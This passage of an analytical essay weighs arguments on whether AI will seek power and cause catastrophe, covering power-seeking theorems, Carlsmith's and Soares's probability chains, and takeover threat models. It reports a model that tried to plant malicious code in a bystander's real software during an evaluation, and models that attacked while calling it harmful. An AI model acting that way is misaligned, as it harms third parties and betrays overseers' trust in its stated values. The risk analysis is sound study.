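That is 10% with ten doors and 0.1% with a thousand. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, confirms that the majority also grows in more complicated environments as the number of similar alternatives increases. In one toy environment, the first theorem guaranteed that at least half of the shuffled reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, and the new one guarantees at least three-quarters. The paper adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it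 best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The arithmetic is correct, but 1/*n* is the probability of shutdown only if every assignment of rewards is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some assignments may be much more likely than others. Suppose developers want the agent to value shutdown most, and their training achieves this 90% of the time. The agent then chooses shutdown at least 90% of the time, however many doors the hallway has.

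The theorem is also about avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do by just staying in room A. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Even in their own model, the more powerful position isn't always the best one to aim for. In one of their examples, one action leads to more power than another (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the second action is best for two-thirds of random reward functions.

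### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn anything about real AI systems from the shuffling. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent can move between any two of them but can never leave, and all it does there is something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By the same theorem, most reward functions then favour going to Dreamland. In the hallway, if Dreamland has 998 states and the only alternatives are rooms A and B, the highest reward is in Dreamland 99.8% of the time.

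If these counts predict behaviour, developers can solve the problem by adding a Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, because they are much the same. But then we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states, and we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state among many.

This is a good objection to the count, and it has the same source as the problem with dividing one goal into a thousand. A pessimist can still explain why an AI would stay out of Dreamland. Companies want AIs to achieve things in the outside world, and an AI with the goal of making diamonds or curing diseases can't do either in Dreamland. This argument is better than the theorem, but it depends on knowing something about the goals that AIs will have, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

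Thorstad also objects that agents act on their own values, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do, three-quarters of the shuffled versions favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks a similar point applies to a superintelligent AI with a reasonable capacity for moral learning.

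Turner now largely agrees with the critics. He has described both of his papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments, and he thinks such arguments give almost no evidence that ordinary training will produce schemers. The theorems are still true, but he rejects the inference from them to trained networks, partly because a similar counting argument would imply that networks never generalise. He also believes he spent thousands of hours on the theorems because he mistakenly thought that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. He now thinks reward mainly controls how strongly training adjusts the network.

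The experiments on o3 count against him on that last point, since later versions sided with their grader more often than earlier ones. Turner's retraction also applies only to language models that get light reinforcement learning after pretraining. He explicitly excludes systems trained to pursue goals autonomously, and he still worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, which is now common.

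### Does the count survive training?

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Kramar of DeepMind, tries to answer the objection that nobody gives an AI a random goal. It considers only the reward functions that fit an agent's training, meaning those under which everything the agent did in training would have been optimal. For the CoinRun agent, these include functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level.

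Then the agent enters a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. Training gave the agent no feedback on the new states, so their rewards could be shuffled and the result would still fit its training. The argument from shuffling therefore applies again. If the agent could keep returning to any of *n* states other than shutdown, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the reward functions that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that minimum is 90%, the same as in a hallway with ten doors.

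The model also favors continuing to run over shutting down, because an agent that shuts down collects the reward for shutdown only once, while one that continues can collect an equal reward repeatedly. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. The proof requires the agent to be patient enough for this advantage to matter, and it assumes that no reward is negative.

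Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions, the most important of which is that training picks the agent's goal uniformly at random from those that fit. This is the random draw that Goertzel objected to, restricted to the goals that training leaves open. It also treats the agent's attitude to each new state as unrelated to anything it has learned. A similar assumption would imply, incorrectly, that the networks that learned to add would fail on nearly every new sum. An agent that learned to accept shutdown in training would probably carry some of that over to new situations, but the theorem can't be used to estimate how much because it assumes that nothing carries over.

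*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a reply that doesn't depend on counting possible goals. It argues that training would reinforce a schemer's goals because they lead the model to behave well and so earn high rewards. Researchers can investigate what training reinforces, but the argument works only if the model already has such goals.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

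An AI with an unintended goal might not try to take power, even if power would help it achieve that goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. In his statement of the thesis, Bostrom infers from the usefulness of certain things that many agents will pursue them, and Gallow thinks this inference fails.

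Thorstad makes the same distinction. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Far fewer people rob banks than want money, and fewer still try to rule the world. He adds that the argument for catastrophe, which he takes from Carlsmith's six-premise version, requires AIs to seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

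A somewhat wrong goal isn't enough to make an AI take power from humans. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something so much that the desire outweighs its concern for people.

Gallow also asks how much follows from rationality alone. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are set at random. How desirable she finds each complete way the world could go is drawn independently, with none favored in advance. In a one-off decision between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. If she has three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being her choice, so rationality alone rules out very little.

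He did find three biases. Sia tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, though the effect can be small. In one illustration with three actions, the chances that she prefers each one are 38%, 33% and 29%. She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get the first prize. If the three possible results are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that preserving desires is a general rule of rationality, arguing that giving up a goal is not the same as failing to pursue a goal one has.

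The third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose that Sia can take one of 26 prizes, which are offered one per day. She takes the first only if she wants it more than all the others, and the probability of that is 1/26. The hallway example works the same way. But Gallow shows that a preference for more choices isn't a preference for survival. Suppose that Sia can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and that each time she survives she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so she is more likely to play. Killing everyone might also leave her with fewer choices, since other people tend to create new decisions for her.

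Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources or developing technology. He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". For example, a person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. He concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow's result weakens the pessimists' argument less if the AI has an ordinary goal. Sia's desires are random down to the last detail, so she might love a world with a thousand diamonds and hate an almost identical one. An AI that wants diamonds wouldn't care about most such details, and would nearly always benefit from more factories. Gallow shows that rationality alone doesn't make agents seek resources. Pessimists can reply that they expect AIs to have simpler goals like this, but they would then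 have to defend that expectation.

### When taking power pays

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If that position's range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there.

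Most real choices give an agent some abilities at the cost of others, and then there may be no fact about which position is more powerful. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it can do so for certain. An agent that only wants to bring about one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 25% instead of 11%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

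Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome it likes can't do better in any other position, whatever its goals. The same is roughly true of near-absolute power. Convergence therefore predicts more about an AI that has a good chance of controlling everything than about one with many rivals of similar strength.

An agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power comes at least partly at another's expense, and this is the relevant case if an AI's goals conflict with ours.

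A rough condition connects these arguments. Suppose an AI rates its prospects on a scale where complete success in taking power is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt would succeed, *s* how well the AI expects to do without trying, and *c* how much it minds what the attempt would do to people, on the same scale. If it maximises expected value, it makes the attempt when

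*p* > *s* + *c*

Two AIs could both find power useful but differ in whether they would try to take it. An AI that gets 60% of what it wants by working with people, and counts the harm from an attempt as equal to losing 30% of what it wants, will try only if its chance of success is above 90%. An AI that gets 1% of what it wants by working with people, and doesn't mind the harm, will try even if its chance is only 2%.

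Pessimists expect *s* and *c* to be tiny and *p* to be high. Gallow argues that we can't assume such low costs for an AI whose desires we don't know, and Thorstad mainly disputes that *c* would be small. His case becomes more important as AIs become more capable. A low chance of success may by itself deter a weak AI. As *p* approaches 1, the AI holds back only if *s* + *c* is at least about 1, so it must either have almost nothing to gain or care about people enough to outweigh the gain. A firm aversion to seizing power, of the kind Carlsmith hopes developers can train, would be enough even if the AI didn't share all human values.

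### Moral answers and actions

Thorstad's evidence that AIs will care comes partly from chatbots. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours so that it could run more medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering without causing unnecessary harm.

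This weakens Russell's scenario, which depends on an AI that takes its instructions absurdly literally. Today's language models don't interpret a request to cure cancer as permission to give people cancer. But the pessimists' argument is about what an AI would do, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question is only indirect evidence of that. Fine-tuning on insecure code also showed that GPT-4o's good answers are fragile.

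A more direct test came from an accident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the evaluation. In its *Incident Report*, AISI (2026) states that it runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, and that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

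So a model can give the right moral answer and still do what it has just called harmful, which makes Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o weak evidence that *c* is large. But Mythos 5 was attacking a software project as part of a task, not trying to take power from humanity, so its behaviour doesn't show that *c* would be small when the stakes are that high. To find out, researchers would have to study what models do when they could gain from harming people, not only how they answer questions about it.

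## Does a long list of things that must go right make survival unlikely?

The other family of arguments for a bad outcome lists the things that must all go right, rather than counting goals. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, used an argument of this kind to explain why he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. People had told him that he seemed to expect catastrophe to come about through some elaborate, unlikely accident. He replied that ruin takes up most of the possible outcomes and survival only a small part.

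An outcome is conjunctive if it needs every one of several conditions, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. In Soares's model survival is conjunctive, so ruin is disjunctive. He sorts the requirements for survival into three groups:

- **The world.** There has to be some way of using an early AGI to stop the world from being destroyed, and a leading developer has to know of it and accept it. That developer needs enough time, which very likely means that nobody else can build AGI for several years, or that everyone who can is cautious and friendly. Governments must not get in the way.
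- **The technical work.** Alignment researchers must have a central part in building AGI. They must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of their work without an AGI to study.
- **The organisations.** The team that gets AGI first must care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs, and avoid the leaks and splits that would hand the technology to others.

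That makes about fifteen requirements. Soares says the list is incomplete, and he doesn't give a probability for any single item. The overall chance can be low even if each requirement is likely to hold. If fifteen requirements were independent and each had an 86% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be about 10%.

He calls this a toy model and admits that some items can substitute for others, since a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team. If ten independent requirements each have an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is 11%. If substitution means that any eight of the ten are enough, the chance of success rises to 68%.

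### Six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists conditions for catastrophe rather than for survival, all of which must be met by 2070. He gave each condition a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given those above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
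| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

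The 40% for disempowerment reflects the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human power. Carlsmith thought that a world with that much damage would be in dire trouble but might still recover. The 5% also includes a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. If such systems can be built by then, his other five figures give about 8%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

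Soares read the report before its release. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low.

### Moderate numbers, opposite answers

Suppose someone who feels fairly confident about everything gives 70% to each of six steps that lead to catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of catastrophe. If the same person instead lists six requirements for survival and gives each 70%, the chance of survival is 12% and the chance of catastrophe is 88%.

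Both multiplications are correct, but this person can't consistently believe both results. If "survival" means that no catastrophe happens, the two probabilities must add up to 100%, so some of the 70% figures have to change. Most people who fill in one list never fill in the other, so they don't discover the inconsistency.

Carlsmith did try it. He shortened his argument to three premises and then turned each into a reason for expecting to be fine. He gave a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems, a 65% chance that safe ones aren't much harder to build if somebody can, and an 80% chance that unsafe ones don't cause a catastrophe even if both of those hopes fail. That gives

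P(no catastrophe) = 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 ≈ 0.95

which agrees with his original 5%. But he had tried to make the versions consistent, and he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the agreement is a weak check.

The forecaster Eli Lifland thought the bias came from more than wording. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he complained that the report asks how people might avoid catastrophe rather than how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He suspected that this framing pushed both Carlsmith and his readers towards low estimates. The two questions differ because a world that reaches 2070 without a disaster may still be in danger in 2071.

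### What the separate probabilities leave open

Even with perfect figures for every item, a list doesn't determine the chance that all of them hold. Take ten requirements at 80% each, so that each one fails in 20% of cases. If the failures never coincided, five requirements would be enough to spoil every case, and the chance that all ten hold would be zero. If all ten failed in exactly the same cases, it would be 80%. In general, if requirement *i* has probability *p*ᵢ,

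max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ

Independence is one possibility between these limits, and so is a hidden common cause. Suppose that humanity is either competent or incompetent, with a 50% chance of each. If it is competent, it meets each requirement 98% of the time, and if not, 62% of the time. The average is 80%, so anyone who looks at a single requirement sees the same figure as before. But

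P(all ten hold) = 0.5 × 0.98^10 + 0.5 × 0.62^10 ≈ 0.409 + 0.004 ≈ 0.41

| How the ten requirements are related | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|
| At least one always fails | 0% |
| Independent | 11% |
| Common cause: competence | 41% |
| All hold or all fail together | 80% |

The common cause also reduces the effect of making the list longer. When the list grows from ten independent requirements to twenty, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all hold falls from 11% to about 1%. With competence as the common cause, it falls only from 41% to 33%, because a competent humanity meets most of the extra requirements too.

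Multiplying is still valid here, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier successes. In the example, the chance of meeting the first requirement is 80%. The chance of meeting the next one rises to 84% after one success, 88% after two, and 97% after nine, because each success makes it more likely that humanity is competent. Using 80% for every requirement ignores this evidence.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

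In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance, and (1/2)^6 is about 1.6%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, these figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets had it at 74%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this case to name a mistake with three parts:

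1. People don't revise their picture of the world enough when they suppose that the earlier stages have gone through. Merely imagining that Trump has won four times changes their minds less than seeing it would.
2. They forget that there may be other routes to the same result.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

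Yudkowsky thought that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to the last of these. To match the markets, a forecaster would have had to give the two remaining stages probabilities of about 90% and 80%, which sounds rash to anyone who has learned to distrust high numbers.

Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive people whose bodies were frozen after death. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his probabilities were conditional, that he could see only one plausible route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He also thought two examples were too few to condemn the method. Businesses use it all the time to estimate how many of the people who take the first step toward a purchase will complete it, and he said this works much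 better than guessing the final figure directly.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a problem that may remain despite Kaufman's care. By Kaufman's figures, the freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, something surprising must have happened. Perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step.

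A business can avoid this problem by counting how many of the customers who reached each step went on to the next, but nobody can observe a hundred worlds where power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and count how many recovered. Carlsmith knew of the fallacy and listed similar worries. He said that his figure leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, and that he would add a percentage point or two for them. He also pointed out that stating an argument in one or two premises can hide how many conditions it depends on.

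### Is incompetence the common cause?

Soares has warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he expected readers to accuse him of the same mistake in reverse. He answers that the requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. He therefore accepts that, however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competently people will act.

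He thinks this chance is small. His main evidence is the response to COVID-19, in which, he says, the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He expects the response to warnings about AI to be no better. He also thinks that only a small part of the AI field works on alignment, and that most of that work doesn't engage with the problems that would kill us.

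In the example with ten requirements, the chance of survival is below 10% only if the chance that humanity is competent is below about 11%. The length of the list therefore matters much less than the case for incompetence. It still matters somewhat, because an incompetent humanity that meets each requirement 62% of the time has a decent chance of meeting one or two but less than a 1% chance of meeting all ten.

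On the other hand, Carlsmith notes that people have sometimes held back from dangerous or disturbing technologies, such as human cloning, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. Accidents also led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, although he thinks this may have done more harm than good. These examples show that people can restrain a technology, but stopping cloning didn't require anyone to solve a hard technical problem, and several of Soares's requirements do.

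Most of the items on the list also describe a single route to safety, in which a careful developer builds an AGI and uses it to protect everybody else. If governments agreed to hold off building AGI for decades, nobody would need to win a race or keep secrets from rivals during that time. Soares mentions other routes but was pessimistic about the ones he knew. A commenter on his post objected that he had left out slow progress and the possibility of a frightening accident followed by a huge effort to avert disaster. These are the alternative routes that Yudkowsky accuses others of forgetting. MIRI, where Soares works, now places its greatest hope in a global ban.

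Not everyone who uses the argument accepts that the problems are connected. Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, writes that humanity has to solve "diverse, hard, independent" problems all at once, under severe time pressure. He gives no evidence that they are independent, and Soares's account of why people fail is a good reason to doubt it.

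Correlation can also lower the chance of survival. Carlsmith notes that safety measures may cost money or reduce a system's abilities, which puts cautious developers at a disadvantage against reckless ones. Suppose the leading developer has a 50% chance of being careful enough and a 50% chance of having a long enough lead. Both would hold 25% of the time if they were independent, but never if being careful always used up the lead. Soares says that survival is more likely than the product of the separate chances, but this is true only if the helpful correlations outweigh harmful ones like this.

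### Ten weak reasons for hope

Optimists can multiply too. The political writer Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, argues that sceptics need only one of their arguments to be right. If there are ten arguments against doom and each has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89

Hanania then lists eight reasons, with probabilities that he says he made up:

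| Reason why AI won't kill everyone | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% |
| Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial | 30% |
| AIs seek power only if somebody programs them to | 25% |
| AI will simply be benevolent | 10% |
| AI will find it useful to negotiate with people | 10% |
| Powerful AIs will keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
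| People misunderstand what intelligence is | 35% |

Multiplying the chances that each is false gives a 12% chance of doom. He then multiplies this by 0.6 twice, once for the chance that a solution exists and once for the chance that politics allows it, and gets 4%. That is the probability of a doom that people could prevent, so the total risk of doom is still 12%.

This is Soares's argument in reverse, and it has the same weakness. Hanania admits that some of his reasons overlap. He suggests that programmed power-seeking may be part of easy alignment, and that his two reasons about the nature and value of intelligence are closely related. Dropping the reason he puts at 25% from each pair raises the chance of doom from 12% to 22%. The eight separate figures alone are consistent with any chance of doom from 0 to 65%.

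He replies that there are more ways to divide the arguments than to combine them, and that spelling out every way of solving alignment would make doom look even less likely. But dividing a reason for hope into parts doesn't raise its total probability. If alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, all the ways it might be easy together have a 30% chance. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the general mistake, in which a long list of alternatives with moderate probabilities makes an event seem much too likely.

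A listed reason must also be enough to prevent doom by itself. Sharply diminishing returns to intelligence would make an AI less formidable, but a slightly cleverer opponent that can copy itself a million times might still win. Hanania's 35% for stagnation is a reason to think that AGI won't arrive, and his other figures give a 19% chance of doom if it does.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A more careful chain was at the centre of a dispute in 2026. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and named five things that might prevent a catastrophe. He put the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents at 10%. If somebody does, he saw a 70% chance that ordinary training is enough to align them, and if it isn't, a 70% chance that researchers find better methods in time. If they don't, he gave 60% to a near miss that frightens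 people into shutting the AI down. Finally, he gave a 20% chance that the AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. So

P(catastrophe) = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

He considered even a 2.6% risk outrageous and estimated a further 8% risk from people misusing AI. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier hopes had failed.

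Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying so is not enough. Harms found that the blogger had used the same evidence at two stages of the argument. Bentham's Bulldog supports the hope for better methods partly by saying that developers can shape an AI's drives with reinforcement learning and train it in many environments, but that stage assumes such training has already failed. A reader pointed out that the blogger had meant present-day alignment methods in general, not one particular technique, and Harms accepted the correction. The correction makes the double counting worse, because the more methods the ordinary-training stage covers, the fewer are left for the next stage.

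Suppose the failure of every ordinary method cuts the chance of finding a better one in time from 70% to 30%. This one correction more than doubles the total, from 2.6% to 6%, which is still far from near-certainty.

Harms also objected that the hope for a near miss itself requires several things to go right: the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. Harms applied the blogger's own remark that five steps at 80% each have only about a one-in-three chance of all happening. Using that figure in place of 60% makes the total 4.4%, or about 10% together with the previous change. But the one-in-three figure treats the steps as independent, which is the mistake Harms is criticising. These steps are correlated too, because an AI that did something terrible enough for everyone to notice would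 also make people more willing to band together and keep the ban.

Harms also criticizes the blogger's suggestion to take "the outside view", a rough estimate based on general uncertainty, at every step. He imagines somebody who divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. The chance of surviving all hundred is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, which implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. That figure would be right if the danger stayed at 1% a year. But someone who has lived alongside superintelligence for sixty years has learned a lot about whether it is safe, and should revise the 99% estimate accordingly.

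Harms lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. A single rogue AI might hold humanity hostage even if most AIs were aligned, or people might gradually lose their influence to AIs without any attack. He would replace the five stages with two questions: will anyone build superintelligence, and if so, will it be fine? He counts a shutdown after a near miss as a way of not building it, since a ban is what MIRI wants. If nobody would shut down a dangerous system, the blogger's remaining figures give a 7.2% chance of catastrophe once somebody builds superintelligence (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8). Harms thinks anyone who puts that conditional chance below 5% is overconfident or uninformed, and on this reading even his optimistic opponent puts it above 5%.

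### One hard requirement or many easy ones

A list is most useful for stopping people from relying on the part they know least about. Soares observes that technical researchers, who can see how badly their own work is going, tend to imagine that the policy people have their side under control, while the policy people imagine the same about the researchers. If survival requires both to succeed, each group should be more worried than it is.

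A long list of requirements is a poor basis for estimating the chance of survival. If there are fifteen requirements and each has an 86% chance of being met, the chance that all are met could be anywhere from 0 to 86%. Adding a sixteenth at 86% doesn't narrow that range unless someone shows how it is related to the others. But however the requirements are related, the chance of meeting them all can't be higher than the chance of meeting the least likely one. If survival truly depends on solving alignment before anyone has an AGI to study, and the chance of doing so is 5%, then the chance of survival is at most 5%, and a pessimist doesn't need to mention leaks, governments or bureaucracy.

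Someone defending a figure above 90% would therefore do better to argue for one requirement in depth than to add more. They would have to show that it is very unlikely to hold and that nothing else could save us if it failed. Soares assumes the second point fifteen times in his list. The list also omits the assumption that a rogue AI would win, as titotal complained in a comment on it.

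## Which other premises are left unstated?

Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post listing Soares's requirements, replied to titotal with reasons to think an early rogue AI would almost certainly win. Most of them concern the limits of human thinking. Evolution never selected people for scientific ability, so he expects engineers who aim for it to do much better. The average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. In the board game Go, only a year passed between an AI's first win against a professional and a professional's last win against the best AI. The program AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of playing itself.

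These reasons make it plausible that an AGI could far outthink people, but it would need more than that to take over. Unlike a Go program, which can practise millions of times and starts each game on roughly equal terms, an AI that tried to take over couldn't rehearse the whole attempt, and its opponents would start with nearly all of the world's factories, money and electricity. Bensinger granted that AI's success at Go proves nothing about sciences that depend on physical data, though he considered it a strong hint.

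Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for gaps of this kind in the whole argument. She divides it into three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, most of those goals would lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe, and systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future from humans. For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if that gap mattered. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

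### Being smarter and being able to win

Pessimists often argue that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, but Grace thinks human power comes mostly from people sharing what they learn and building on it over generations. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in present-day America who can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. If Grace is right, anyone who expects an AI somewhat smarter than one person to invent better weapons than a whole society is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

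Much of a person's power comes from what other people allow them to do. An AI without wages, property or legal rights might do brilliant work and gain little influence from it, because the proceeds would go to its owners. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and weather is chaotic enough that an AI may not be able to forecast it much further ahead than people can.

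Grace accepts that whether AIs could take over the world depends on how much thinking they do in total. They probably couldn't if all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. Since she wrote in 2022, developers have begun to run AI agents in large teams, which makes the comparison with a single clever person less reassuring.

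There is also less doubt that AI can go well beyond the best humans in some sciences. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, noted that Sable, the fictional AI that takes over the world in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was then perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of it appeared in November 2026. But proving a theorem doesn't require a laboratory or anyone's cooperation, and nobody is trying to prevent it, so this success is weak evidence of how an AI would do in a conflict with people.

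Kraus adds that each obstacle Sable overcomes suggests a defence. AI companies could guard their models better, biology labs could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read everything a more powerful system writes. A rogue AI might also face billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. This reply makes the premise about winning depend on the premise about goals. If alignment works for most AIs and fails for one, that one would find it much harder to win.

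Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that Grace's objections either have answers already or no longer apply if the argument is restated slightly. For example, even if the first superhuman systems can't take over, a later one will be able to. This version is easier to defend because it sets no deadline for a takeover. But the ability needed for a takeover will rise in the meantime, as people gain experience and get help from other AIs, so the argument also needs the premise that AI's abilities will grow faster than human defences.

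### Only one try

Even an AI that could win would be less dangerous if people had already found and corrected its faults. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work on the first try after it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They run the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. They give Microsoft as an example of something between powerless and all-powerful, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through a similar range, in which people can observe and correct problems. They also point out that language models became far more controllable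 between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. In the story, how quickly the dragons grow up makes little difference, because they will roast their masters once they are mature. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help make them safe.

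Even if AI improves gradually, there may be a first moment when an attempt to take over would succeed, and no earlier test can reproduce that moment exactly. Gradual progress still helps if faults become visible beforehand. If a fault has a 10% chance of becoming visible in each generation of AI, the chance of seeing it within ten generations is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. But the chance of seeing it in time is zero if it appears only when the AI could take over, however many generations come first. People who rely on trial and error assume that dangerous faults will become visible beforehand, and the fact that some models recognise tests is a reason to doubt this.

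The number of generations depends on how fast AI improves. Some pessimists expect improvement to become explosive once AIs design better AIs. Grace replies that feedback loops can run at very different speeds, since technology has been helping people improve technology for centuries. AI now does much of the work of building new AI, so the loop clearly exists. But a confident prediction of disaster still requires evidence that the loop will run too fast for errors to be corrected.

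### How strongly must an AI pursue its goals?

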